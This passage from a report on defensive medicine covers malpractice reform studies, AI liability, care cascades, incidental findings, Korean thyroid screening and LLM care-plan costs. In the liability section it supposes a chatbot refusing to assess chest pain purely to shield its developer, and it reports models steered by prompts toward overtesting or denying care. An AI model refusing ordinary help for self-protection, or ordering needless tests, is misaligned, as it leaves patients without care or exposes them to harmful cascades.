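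A later and stronger legal change had almost no effect. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina raised the standard for suing over emergency care to gross negligence, which protects doctors from liability for ordinary mistakes. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared Medicare patients' emergency visits in these states with visits in neighboring states from 1997 to 2011. Advanced imaging and hospital admissions did not fall in any of the three states, and charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%.

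In cardiology, lower liability changed which tests doctors chose more than how many patients they tested. After nine states adopted damage caps between 2003 and 2005, their doctors tested about as many Medicare patients for coronary artery disease as doctors in 20 states without caps. But they were 24% less likely to begin with angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries. They also referred 21% fewer patients for angiography after a stress test, and 23% fewer patients went on to have an artery widened or bypassed. These estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in angiography as a first test could be anywhere from 7% to 40%. Still, they suggest that doctors who worry less about lawsuits accept more uncertainty.

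Courtemanche and Garuccio see no clear effect on diagnostic testing across more than 100 findings on malpractice reform. Some studies found less imaging after reform, several found no change, and one found that damage caps increased Medicare spending on imaging. Caps more consistently reduced care outside diagnosis and childbirth, usually without measurable harm. This pattern is surprising because unnecessary testing is the standard example of defensive medicine. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a null result can mean either that a law did nothing or that the data were too noisy to show its effect. Few of the older studies use recent methods that correct for states changing their laws at different times.

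### Immunity and accusation

Damage caps make lawsuits less costly, but the US military health system came closer to abolishing them. Between 2003 and 2013, active-duty personnel could not sue over care from military doctors on a base, but they could sue over care at a civilian facility. Their families could sue in either place. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared on-base and off-base hospital care for active-duty patients, then used the same comparison among families to remove any general difference between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to places where they could sue.

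Under both approaches, immunity reduced hospital care by about 5%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The researchers found no sign that deaths or readmissions increased, but they did not consider that evidence conclusive. The study is the best evidence that liability itself increases testing, because the same system treated patients who could sue and patients who could not. Its results may not apply directly to other hospitals, because military doctors are more likely to be salaried and active-duty patients are healthier than average.

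Other studies follow doctors after an accusation. *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) compared accused emergency doctors in Florida with similar colleagues who faced no claim. On average, doctors learn of a claim more than a year after the patient's injury, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the accusation from that of the original case. Accused doctors then discharged 9% fewer patients, spent 5% more on each patient, and ordered more laboratory tests and scans.

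Doctors accused by a pregnant patient treated all their patients more intensively. If they had been correcting a mistake, the change should have appeared mainly in patients like the one who complained. Doctors also reacted as strongly to claims that failed as to claims that led to a payment. The researchers examined services known to be either useful or of little value, such as scans for uncomplicated low back pain, which rarely help, and found that the increase was not limited to the useful ones. Because few doctors face a claim in any one year, Carroll and colleagues estimate that all allegations together raise spending in emergency departments by only about 1%.

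Research from China points to the same mechanism. Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, linked insurance records from one city to its malpractice lawsuits. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, but patients did no better. Departments not named in the lawsuit also reacted, and the effect disappeared within ten weeks. Doctors responded about equally whether their hospital won or lost, and far more strongly when someone physically attacked a colleague. Fang and colleagues conclude that doctors were reacting mainly to psychological burdens rather than financial costs.

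The size and duration of this reaction are less certain. *Medical litigation on diagnostic tests* (Kim and Li, 2024) found that the share of MRI scans that were positive fell in Chinese hospitals after litigation, because the number of negative scans rose. Hospitals that lost in court overtested more than those that won, which conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding. Hospital-level data from China also suggest a more lasting effect, with spending per visit rising 2.8% in the year of a lawsuit and up to 8.8% in the long run.

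### Why surveys and natural experiments disagree

Surveys suggest that nearly every doctor in a high-risk field practices defensively, yet most legal reforms barely change how much testing doctors do. These findings can both be true because the surveys count doctors whom fear of lawsuits has ever influenced, while the natural experiments measure how much ordering falls when one part of the law changes. If most defensive orders also have some clinical purpose, as the 36 hospital doctors reported, doctors will keep placing many of them after the law changes.

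Damage caps also do little about the lost time, worry and possible harm to reputation that doctors dislike most about malpractice claims. Carroll and colleagues note that nearly all US doctors carry malpractice insurance, that premiums traditionally do not rise with a doctor's own record of claims, and that few doctors pay damages themselves even when they lose. A claim takes up 2.7 to 5 working days on average, and the claims in the Florida data took over two years to resolve. Caps cut payouts by 20% to 30%, but the evidence that they reduce the number of claims is weaker. Doctors' sense of their own risk hardly depends on their state's laws. Studies of total spending can also miss part of the effect, because accused doctors see fewer patients while doing more for each one.

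This explanation fits the emergency-care reforms less well, because they made it harder to sue at all. Some doctors may not have known about the change or trusted it. Waxman and colleagues suggest that resource-intensive care may remain the easiest course in a hospital emergency department, where scanners are close by and doctors have little information about the patient.

The studies support the view that fear of lawsuits makes doctors test more, but only to a limited extent. Removing the threat of lawsuits entirely cut testing by about a fifth in the military hospitals, which are an unusual health system, and ordinary legal reforms have had smaller or inconsistent effects. Much of the testing that remained in those hospitals was presumably useful, but any that was not must have had a cause other than fear of lawsuits.

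### Payment, patients, habit and knowledge

One likely cause is fee-for-service payment, under which a clinic earns money for each test. A defensive scan both protects the doctor and brings in revenue, so the two motives are hard to tell apart in billing records. Harvard School of Public Health reports that Mello and colleagues thought changing this system would probably save more money than malpractice reform. The military study involved many salaried doctors, who had less to gain from testing. Fee-for-service doctors might respond less to immunity, because they would still earn money from the tests, or more, because they would have more unneeded tests to cut.

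Patients' demands also push doctors to order tests. A patient who expects a scan and does not get one may be dissatisfied, and may be more willing to sue if something goes wrong later. However, patient demand cannot easily explain the Florida results, because patients in an emergency department rarely choose their doctor.

Habit can keep defensive care going after its original cause has faded. Courts judge doctors against professional standards, so once most doctors order a scan for a given complaint, omitting it starts to look negligent. Doctors can also fear that missing a disease will harm the patient, which would lead them to overtest even if they couldn't be sued. Healthcare Dive cites a survey in which 97% of emergency physicians admitted to ordering medically unnecessary tests out of fear of error and uncertainty about the patient's condition.

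Limited knowledge seems to explain only a small part of the problem. In July 2026 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies US internists, published *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services*. The study covers 7,089 internists and nearly 900,000 of their Medicare patients, and compares the doctors by their scores on the board's knowledge assessment, the LKA. Among patients of the top-scoring quarter of doctors, 28.6% received at least one of 25 low-value services, compared with 31% for the bottom quarter. The gap was wider for unnecessary diagnostic and preventive tests (8.7% against 10.4%) than for imaging (13.2% against 13.8%).

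Even if knowledge caused the whole gap, bringing every internist up to the top group's level would still leave more than a quarter of patients receiving low-value care. Knowledge may not have caused the whole gap, since better-informed doctors may also work in better-run clinics. ABIM also has an interest in showing that its assessment matters. Many doctors order tests despite knowing the guidelines against them, so being well informed may not be enough to make an AI system test sparingly.

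### Who is liable when an AI system gets it wrong?

In most uses of clinical AI in 2026, a licensed clinician makes or approves the decision, so ordinary malpractice law applies. A patient harmed by a bad recommendation can sue the clinician who followed it, and often the hospital that employs the clinician. The patient may also sue the developer, for instance by arguing that the software was a defective product. The AI system itself cannot be sued, since it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

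Much about that last kind of case remains unsettled in the United States. Courts have no uniform rule on when software counts as a product, or on how to divide blame between a developer, a hospital that configured the system and a doctor who relied on it. By contrast, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026.

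The gap is widest for agents that act without a clinician's approval on each case, at levels A3 and A4 in Liu and Liu's scheme. If no clinician saw the patient, it is unclear who owed the duty of care. It is also unclear whether a court should compare the agent with a competent doctor or with other AI systems. Utah's waivers do not by themselves determine who compensates an injured patient.

### Developers who fear a missed disease

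Doctors seem to react to lawsuits because they lose working days and sleep over them. An AI agent loses neither, so liability would have to influence it through the people who build, supervise or pay for it. A developer that expects lawsuits over missed tumors but not over needless scans has a motive to make its model recommend the scan. It could write instructions to that effect, penalize a missed disease more than a false alarm in training, or release only versions that pass a strict test for misses. The model would then have an objective that gives missed disease too much weight, even if that objective did not mention lawsuits.

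This route follows from the incentives, but it is conjecture. None of the human studies tested it, and a company may respond differently from a doctor. Companies probably worry less than doctors about the strain of a lawsuit and more about the money. A company's design decision also affects every patient, so a small change in a model's caution could alter far more orders than one frightened doctor could. Some language models already produce care plans that resemble defensive medicine, but they could have learned this from doctors' writing, even if no developer was worried about lawsuits.

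A developer worried about lawsuits could also have its chatbot do less, like the Pennsylvania surgeons who gave up trauma work. The chatbot might decline to assess chest pain and tell the user to see a doctor. That protects the company but passes the decision to someone else, who may order the tests. Doctronic's cautious referrals in Utah are an example.

An agent's records could push developers toward more testing or less. An agent can log every test it considered and rejected, which would give a patient's lawyer clear evidence after a missed diagnosis. The same logs could also be evidence that an agent had ordered thousands of scans with almost no benefit, which is hard to detect from the scattered notes of individual doctors. If insurers or regulators began to act on such evidence, overtesting would become riskier for the developer than it now is for a doctor.

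### Clinicians who fear overruling the machine

An experiment provides evidence for part of a second route, in which a doctor follows up a finding because an AI system has flagged it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases, one involving a missed brain bleed and the other a missed abnormality in the chest. The radiologist missed the problem in every version, and the researchers randomly varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

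In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, and half did when both had missed it. That share fell to about a third among participants who also learned the AI's false omission rate, which is how often patients cleared by the AI do have the abnormality.

The team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in 2026, again using a brain scan that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had called clear. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% did when the radiologist had read it twice. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

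| What participants learned | Share who blamed the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew its false omission rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan once (follow-up) | 75% |
| AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan twice (follow-up) | 53% |

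A radiologist who knows these figures has a reason to accept an alert, or at least to take a second look. If the alert is wrong, recommending another scan is the easiest way to be safe. The patient then goes through follow-up because the system raised a possibility the doctor didn't believe in. A more sensitive AI system would cause more of these cases, even if it never ordered a test itself.

The experiments do not show that radiologists behave this way. The participants were laypeople judging short invented cases, and AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up study cannot predict what happens in real courts. Every case also involved a real bleed or abnormality. Nobody had to judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for an invasive test, so we don't know whether jurors would punish that too. If they did, the pressure to agree with the AI would be weaker. Similar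 pressure might apply when an agent drafts an order for a blood panel instead of flagging an image, since the doctor might fear refusing a test that later looks important. This is plausible but remains conjecture.

The same results suggest that if a hospital kept and disclosed its AI system's error rates, doctors might be safer declining a needless follow-up. Bernstein, quoted by Brown University, says people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

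### Clinics and insurers with money at stake

Payment could influence an agent more directly than liability, because whoever deploys the agent can usually write its instructions without retraining the model. A clinic that earns a fee for each scan could tell its agent to look for every service a patient might qualify for. An insurer that keeps whatever it does not spend could tell its agent to look for reasons to refuse coverage.

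The physician and computer scientist Isaac Kohane has shown that simply giving a model a different role can change its recommendation. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes the case of a boy of short stature who had low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. When a researcher asked GPT-4 to assess the case as a pediatric endocrinologist, it recommended growth hormone. When asked to assess the same facts as an insurance representative, it gave a scientifically grounded argument for denying the treatment.

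This is evidence that a one-sentence instruction can move a model from more care to less. But it is a single case about a treatment, not a test, and the model is several generations old. The prompt changed the model's role, not who would take the blame, so the case does not show how a model responds to liability. It also does not show what a hospital would write in its prompts. Kohane worries that hospitals with thin margins might favor AI that increases billing, which is a reasonable forecast but not yet a finding about overtesting.

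Efforts to cut care are better documented. Insurers already use AI when deciding whether to authorize care, and a 2023 class action accuses UnitedHealthcare of using a flawed algorithm to deny claims. Kohane estimates that lowering authorization rates by 3% across the system could redirect billions of dollars. Medicare's WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026. It pays technology companies a share of the savings when their reviews prevent spending on selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste. These companies gain nothing from overtesting, but they may profit from blocking a scan that a patient needs. A clinic's agent and an insurer's agent could therefore make different recommendations about an MRI for the woman with back pain, even if both ran on the same model.

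## What can follow from one unneeded test?

An unneeded test that costs little can still lead to expensive or risky care. *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (Mold and Stein, 1986) introduced the idea of a cascade, the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that one result sets off. Each step may be a sensible response to the one before it, even if the first test was unneeded.

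A hypothetical 70-year-old man with no heart disease is about to have a cataract removed. Before the operation, the clinic routinely records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. His shows a slight delay in the signal, which is usually harmless. His doctor repeats the ECG, finds the same delay and refers him to a cardiologist, who orders an ultrasound of the heart and an exercise stress test. The stress test is unclear, so the cardiologist threads a tube into his heart's arteries to look for a blockage. This procedure carries a small risk of bleeding or stroke. If the arteries are clear, he has worried for weeks for nothing, but if one is slightly narrowed, he may take pills and have check-ups for the rest of his life.

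### How often the ECG leads further

*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) measured how many Medicare patients had a cascade of further care after an ECG before cataract surgery. Routine testing before this surgery does not improve outcomes, so the ECG was unlikely to help them. The study compared 12,408 patients who had an ECG with 97,775 who had no heart test before surgery, and counted heart-related care over 90 days. None of the patients had known heart disease.

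About 16% of the ECG group had at least one event that could have been part of a cascade. But older people often have heart tests anyway, and many in the comparison group had such events too. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the researchers attributed 5 to 11 extra events per 100 patients to the ECG. The table gives their higher estimates.

| Event | Extra events per 1,000 people who had the ECG |
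|---|---|
| Ultrasound of the heart | 29 |
| Stress test | 20 |
| Another ECG | 18 |
| First visit to a heart specialist | 14 |
| New heart diagnosis | 12 |
| Scan of blood flow in the heart muscle | 9 |
| Portable heart monitor | 7 |
| Tube into the heart (catheterization) | 1.5 |
| Hospital stay for a heart problem | 1.5 |

So most people who have the ECG have no cascade, and very few get as far as the man in the example. But the extra care from cascades cost up to $565 per person who had the ECG, while the ECG itself cost about $50. Across Medicare, that comes to roughly $35 million a year in follow-up care after $3.3 million of ECGs.

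The ECG may not have caused all of this. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per person in the ECG group, three times the difference in heart-related spending, and an ECG is unlikely to explain so much. Some of these patients were probably sicker than their records showed, or had doctors who order more care of every kind. But visits to a heart specialist for an unspecified "abnormal finding" were about three times as common in the ECG group, as a real cascade would produce. The claims data can't show which follow-up tests helped someone.

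### Why doctors keep going

Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) also surveyed US internists, in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*. Of the 376 doctors in the final sample, nearly all had seen a cascade follow an incidental finding, meaning a result unrelated to the reason for the test. About 87% said cascades had harmed their patients, mostly through worry, the burden of treatment or cost, and 16% reported physical harm. At least once a month, 31% of the doctors saw cascades that found nothing important, while 15% saw useful ones. The response rate was 45%, and the answers depend on memory, so these figures are rough.

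The doctors also explained why they had followed up their most recent finding, for which more than half knew of no guideline. Of the doctors, 59% thought the finding was clinically important, 44% were following local norms, 31% feared a lawsuit and 20% said the patient had asked. Fear of lawsuits therefore affects the follow-up as well as the first order, and doctors have more reason to fear one once an abnormal result is in the record. About a fifth of the doctors had been sued for malpractice, and 11% of those had been sued over a missed follow-up.

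A third of the doctors said a useful cascade had made them more likely to order the same first test again, although one lucky find is weak evidence that the test will help the next patient.

### Many tests at once

Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it, which gives the test a specificity of 95%. If a healthy person has 20 such tests, and the results are independent of one another:

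chance that all 20 are normal = 0.95²⁰, or about 36%

chance of at least one abnormal result = 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%

| Independent tests | At least one false alarm, 95% specificity | At least one false alarm, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Real tests are not independent. Two liver enzymes tend to rise together, and a badly handled blood sample can distort several results at once. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer people. If the 20 tests were really 10 pairs that always agreed, a healthy person's chance of at least one abnormal result would fall from 64% to 40%. The average would still be one abnormal result per person, but most people would have none and the rest would have at least two.

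When abnormal results cluster, an agent can also mistake two related results for independent evidence of disease. In the earlier invented example, a positive test raises the chance of disease from 0.2% to 3.5%. A second positive would raise it to 39% if its errors were independent, but would add nothing if it only repeated the first error. An agent that ignored the connection could wrongly conclude that the patient needs a biopsy.

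Such panels are common, and language models often add them to care plans. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* traces the panels to the 1960s, when new technology let laboratories run many tests together and false positives led to what doctors called "million dollar workups". It also found that patients in the US veterans' health system had at least one low-value test before almost half of 69,070 cataract operations. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) found that 19% of 75,275 Medicare patients had a routine ECG, urine test or thyroid test at their annual wellness visit.

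### What scans find by accident

A scan resembles a panel because it shows everything in view, including organs nobody was asking about. An unexpected finding, often a small mass, is called an incidentaloma. O’Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, pooled 240 studies with 627,073 patients to estimate how often scans produce such findings. The rate was 45% for computed tomography (CT) of the chest, 38% for CT of the colon (findings outside the colon only), 34% for MRI of the heart, and 22% for MRI of the spine or brain.

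The chance that an incidentaloma is cancer depends heavily on the organ. It was 42% in the breast, 28% in the ovary and thyroid, and about a quarter in the kidney, but below 1% in the brain and adrenal glands. In one review of chest CT, 917 incidental findings needed further investigation and 19 were definitely cancer, which is about 48 investigations for each definite cancer.

These rates vary a lot between studies, partly because radiologists have no agreed definition of an incidentaloma. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* counted only findings that might be serious, and its rate for brain MRI was about a tenth of O'Sullivan's. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* gives that review's rate for the brain and body together as 3.9%, or 12.8% including findings of uncertain seriousness. The uncertain findings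 seem the most likely to start a long cascade, because the scan gives no clear reason either to act or to stop.

RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks* reports that companies now sell whole-body MRI to healthy people, although the American College of Radiology said in 2023 that there was not enough evidence to recommend it. A research summary from Tools for Practice, *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening* (2026), reports that about 94% of people have some abnormality on the scan, up to 30% need further investigation, and 1.1% to 1.6% turn out to have cancer. No randomized trial has compared people who have the scan with people who don't, and there are no data on deaths.

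In a study described in Fred Hutch's *Whole-body MRI and cancer screening* (2025), only two of 22 healthy adults had completely clear reports. The others' findings led to eight ultrasounds, six CT scans, two mammograms, two more MRIs and a biopsy, and one person had cancer. A group of 22 is too small to give a reliable rate. The largest recent review, of 9,024 people, found cancer in 1.57%, but the share who had a biopsy ranged from 2% to 22% between studies, according to *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program*. How a clinic responds to findings may therefore matter as much as the scan, though Diagnostic Imaging (2025) notes that several of the studies had incomplete follow-up.

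In *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides, 2025), doctors at Prenuvo, which sells the scans, object to calling this cancer yield modest. They point out that mammography finds cancer in only 0.4% to 0.5% of screens, and CT screening of heavy smokers in about 1%. The comparison is less favorable to whole-body MRI than it looks, because a mammogram examines one organ, often in women who had one a year or two earlier, while a first whole-body scan can pick up slow-growing tumors that have accumulated for years in many organs. Some of those tumors may also be overdiagnoses.

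### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea is the best-documented case of screening that found many cancers but mostly did not help patients. The national cancer screening program that began in 1999 did not include the thyroid, but clinics offered a neck ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* that thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold in about two decades while deaths stayed flat.

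Nearly all the patients were treated. According to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, about two-thirds had extensive surgery that left them needing replacement hormone for life. Of more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord.

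Differences between rich and poor also point to overdiagnosis. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that Koreans with high incomes had more screening, more thyroid cancer and more surgical complications, but those with low incomes were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, people with high incomes had lower rates of both illness and death. The simplest explanation is that screening found many harmless thyroid cancers in people who could afford it.

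Diagnoses peaked in 2012 and then fell, as did operations and their complications. *Incidence of hypoparathyroidism on the wane* (Shim, 2020) gives the following rates.

| Per 100,000 people | 2007 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer diagnoses | 38.3 | 73 | 44.1 |
| Thyroid operations | 34.8 | 70 | 22.2 |
| Hypoparathyroidism after surgery | 2.6 | 7 | 3.3 |

The public debate about overdiagnosis began in 2014, too late to have started the fall in incidence. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) suggests that new guidelines helped. In 2010, Korean specialists advised against needle biopsies of most nodules smaller than half a centimeter. The timing fits, but the study is descriptive and can't prove that the guideline caused the fall. The study also found that the national death rate from thyroid cancer had been falling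 since the early 2000s, so screening may have saved some lives, though far fewer than the rise in diagnoses would suggest.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, worry that the reaction to overdiagnosis went too far. Among patients diagnosed in 2013, 0.76 per 1,000 died of thyroid cancer each year, compared with 2.70 per 1,000 among those diagnosed in 2018. Part of this rise is expected, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the remaining patients are sicker on average, and the death rate per patient goes up even if the number of deaths doesn't. Diagnoses fell by about 45%, which could nearly double the rate on its own, but the rate more than tripled. The 2018 patients were also followed for at most two years, which could raise their annual rate because advanced cancers tend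 to kill early. These effects may account for the whole rise, but the data don't rule out that doctors missed some dangerous tumors.

Diagnoses have since risen again, and thyroid cancer was Korea's most common cancer in 2023, according to *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea* (Jung and Jung, 2026). *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* reports 35,440 new cases that year, compared with 3,407 in 1999.

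### When following up is right

Some incidental findings save lives, so ignoring them all would be dangerous. In the internist survey, 91% of doctors had seen a cascade uncover something important that they could act on, and 59% had seen one uncover cancer. Incidental findings can also get too little follow-up. *Diagnosis of cancer in the Emergency Department* describes a study by Munk and colleagues of 480 patients, in which only about half of the suspected cancers found by accident led to a referral.

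Guniganti and Kierans (2026), two radiologists whose hospital offers whole-body MRI, argue in *Reply to Letter to the Editor* that good reporting can limit cascades. They say that 10% to 25% of scans have findings that matter or need follow-up. At their hospital, nurse practitioners explain the results in plain language and say clearly whether the patient needs to do anything. In the radiologists' experience, most other findings then cause little distress or needless follow-up. They offer no comparison with patients who got an ordinary report, but the approach addresses a problem that the internists described, since two-thirds of them wanted reports to include evidence-based advice on what to do next.

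A good guideline includes a point at which to stop testing. The American College of Radiology advises against further evaluation of thyroid nodules found by accident if they are smaller than 1.5 centimeters, or 1 centimeter in people under 35. But a guideline can prolong a cascade of tests. For adrenal incidentalomas that did not need surgery, US advice from 2009 was to repeat the scan after three to six months and then every year for one or two years, although O'Sullivan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% were cancer. European advice from 2016 allows doctors to stop after one CT scan if the mass is small and looks benign. In 2018, O'Sullivan and colleagues knew of no US or European guidelines for incidental findings in the spine, breast, brain, colon, prostate or parotid gland.

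### If one agent handled every step

All of this evidence comes from care that people ordered and followed up. We can only infer what would happen if a clinical AI agent handled both the first test and everything after it. Such an agent would be at the highest level of Liu and Liu's scheme.

One agent in charge of the whole process could do better than several doctors. It would be less likely to lose track of a suspected cancer between the emergency department and the clinic. It could also predict its own follow-up when deciding on the first test. If it predicted that it would do nothing about a slight delay on an ECG, it would have less reason to record the ECG.

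An agent that gives too much weight to the risk of missing disease could make the same mistake at every step. In the cataract example, the surgeon's clinic, the family doctor and the cardiologist each had a chance to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmless finding can lead to four further steps and that doctors go on to the next step half the time. About 6% of patients then reach the last one. If the agent goes on 80% of the time, 41% do. An agent only somewhat more cautious than a doctor at each step could therefore put far more people through a biopsy.

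Follow-up also takes doctors' time, and 69% of the internists said that cascades had wasted theirs. That burden probably discourages some needless tests. An agent can place another order in seconds, so it would lack this restraint unless its designers built in a similar one.

Training could make the problem worse. If designers rewarded an agent for each cancer it confirmed, it would learn from Korea's records that neck ultrasound is an excellent test, since a cheap scan led to tens of thousands of correct diagnoses a year. To learn otherwise, the agent would need data on deaths and surgical complications years later, both for people who had the scan and for similar people who didn't.

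## Do language models recommend more care than doctors?

Large language models usually recommend more tests, referrals and medicines than the patient's doctor did when researchers ask them to write a full care plan, but they usually advise against a particular test if guidelines do too. These findings come from two studies published in October 2026 and seem at first to conflict. The models in both studies only gave written advice, so the findings are not evidence about agents that place orders themselves.

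### Care plans for 200 visits

Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues published the study of full care plans in *NEJM AI*. They took 200 anonymized notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and gave 24 AI systems the information each patient had presented with, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). Each system wrote a plan, which the researchers compared with the treating physician's recorded plan. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection of medical notes, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Separate LLMs then identified the orders in both sets of plans and priced them at 2026 Medicare rates.

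Twenty of the systems were general-purpose models. Their plans cost an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. In the table, the referral figures are each total minus the cost of tests, and the medicine counts come from Yesil (2026), *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*. The totals exclude the price of the medicines.

| Average per visit | Physicians | General-purpose models |
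|---|---|---|
| Tests and referrals together | $97 | $314 |
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| Specialist referrals | about $26 | about $138 |
| New medicines | 0.59 | 1.14 |

Tests and referrals contribute about equally to the gap in dollars, but the relative difference is much larger for referrals. The models recommended 2.5 times as much spending on tests as the physicians did, and about five times as much on referrals. If a specialist visit cost $130, the models would have averaged one referral per patient, and the physicians one for every five patients. The specialist may also order further tests, which nobody could have priced from the original plan.

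All 24 systems recommended more expensive care than the physicians did. Among the general-purpose models, the average cost per visit ranged from $209 to $599. The four systems built for medicine recommended care that cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians' did, according to Yesil, which is well within the range of the general-purpose models.

Much of the extra testing went to patients whose doctors had ordered no tests, who made up 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests for 45% to 79% of these patients, or 60 to 105 people. The models therefore spread tests over many more people than the physicians did. The physicians tested only the other 67 patients, but fairly heavily, spending about $212 on tests for each.

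Models most often added a complete blood count, a comprehensive metabolic panel (covering the kidneys, liver, salts and blood sugar), hemoglobin A1c (average blood sugar over recent months), a thyroid test and a cholesterol panel. Stanford Health Policy says the additions were often a boilerplate panel. Medicare pays well under $100 for all five, so an average excess of $105 must also include some costlier tests, such as scans.

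A cheap panel can still start a cascade. The comprehensive metabolic panel contains 14 measurements, each with a chance of a false alarm. A model that adds this panel to dozens of visits will create some abnormal results that somebody has to explain or recheck.

### Telling the models to spend less

Aran and colleagues also tried adding instructions about cost. Yesil reports that telling the models to be aware of costs lowered the average plan from 3.2 times the physicians' cost to 2.5 times, or roughly $243 a visit. A stricter instruction to keep care parsimonious but safe lowered it to 1.4 times, or roughly $136. The stricter instruction removed about four-fifths of the excess over the physicians' cost and made the average plan cheaper than the most restrained model's plans had been without it.

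The models can therefore write much leaner plans than they do by default, but the leaner plans may not be better. A model prompted to save money might drop a routine thyroid test or the one scan a patient needed, and the average cost would fall either way. TechTarget describes one of the instructions as asking the models to be extremely unwilling to spend money, and a doctor who followed that instruction literally would miss things. Judging the prompts would require knowing which orders the models dropped and how many of those the patients needed.

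### How much of the extra care was wasteful?

Some of the extra care was probably useful. The researchers judged that nearly a fifth of the AI plans included tests or other orders that clinical guidelines recommend and the physician had omitted. This share can't be applied to the $216 gap, because the same plan might contain one kidney test that the patient needed and four tests that the patient didn't. The extra care in the remaining plans wasn't all waste either, since many reasonable decisions aren't based on a guideline.

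Other evidence also suggests that doctors' plans are a poor standard for judging models. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) turned *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, into thousands of invented patient scenarios with model answers. Nine primary care physicians then wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios. An automated grader found that 50.5% of their plans followed the reference when they worked alone and 70.0% did after they had seen an AI system's recommendations, mostly because they left out less of the recommended care. Nearly all of the researchers work for Google, which makes both the models they tested and the model that did the grading, so an independent team should repeat the work. But if unaided doctors do omit recommended care this often, part of the gap in the *NEJM AI* study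 reflects doctors doing too little.

It is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Bergamaschi and colleagues themselves cite a primary care study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI system's. Doctors also don't usually depart from guidelines when they skip a blood panel for a patient who came in with something unrelated.

### Weak points in the cost comparison

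The models had only read about patients whom the doctors had seen. A doctor who has watched the office worker with back pain walk in and climb onto the examination table knows things that may never be written in the note, and may also know that her blood tests were normal last month. In the earlier invented example, a test was worth ordering if the probability of disease was 2% and worthless if it was 0.2%. After an examination, a doctor could correctly put a patient's probability at 0.2%, while a careful reader of the note could not justify a figure below 2%. It would then be reasonable for the reader to order the extra test, given what the note said, even though the patient would gain nothing from it.

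The notes may also make the doctors look more restrained than they were. A busy physician might write "labs today" without listing them, or leave a routine blood test to a nurse and never mention it, whereas LLMs tend to write everything out. The LLMs that did the pricing had to interpret both styles, and a line such as "consider an MRI if the pain persists" is hard to classify. If they counted such suggestions as orders, they inflated the cost of the AI plans, because a doctor seeing the patient can wait to see whether the pain persists before ordering one.

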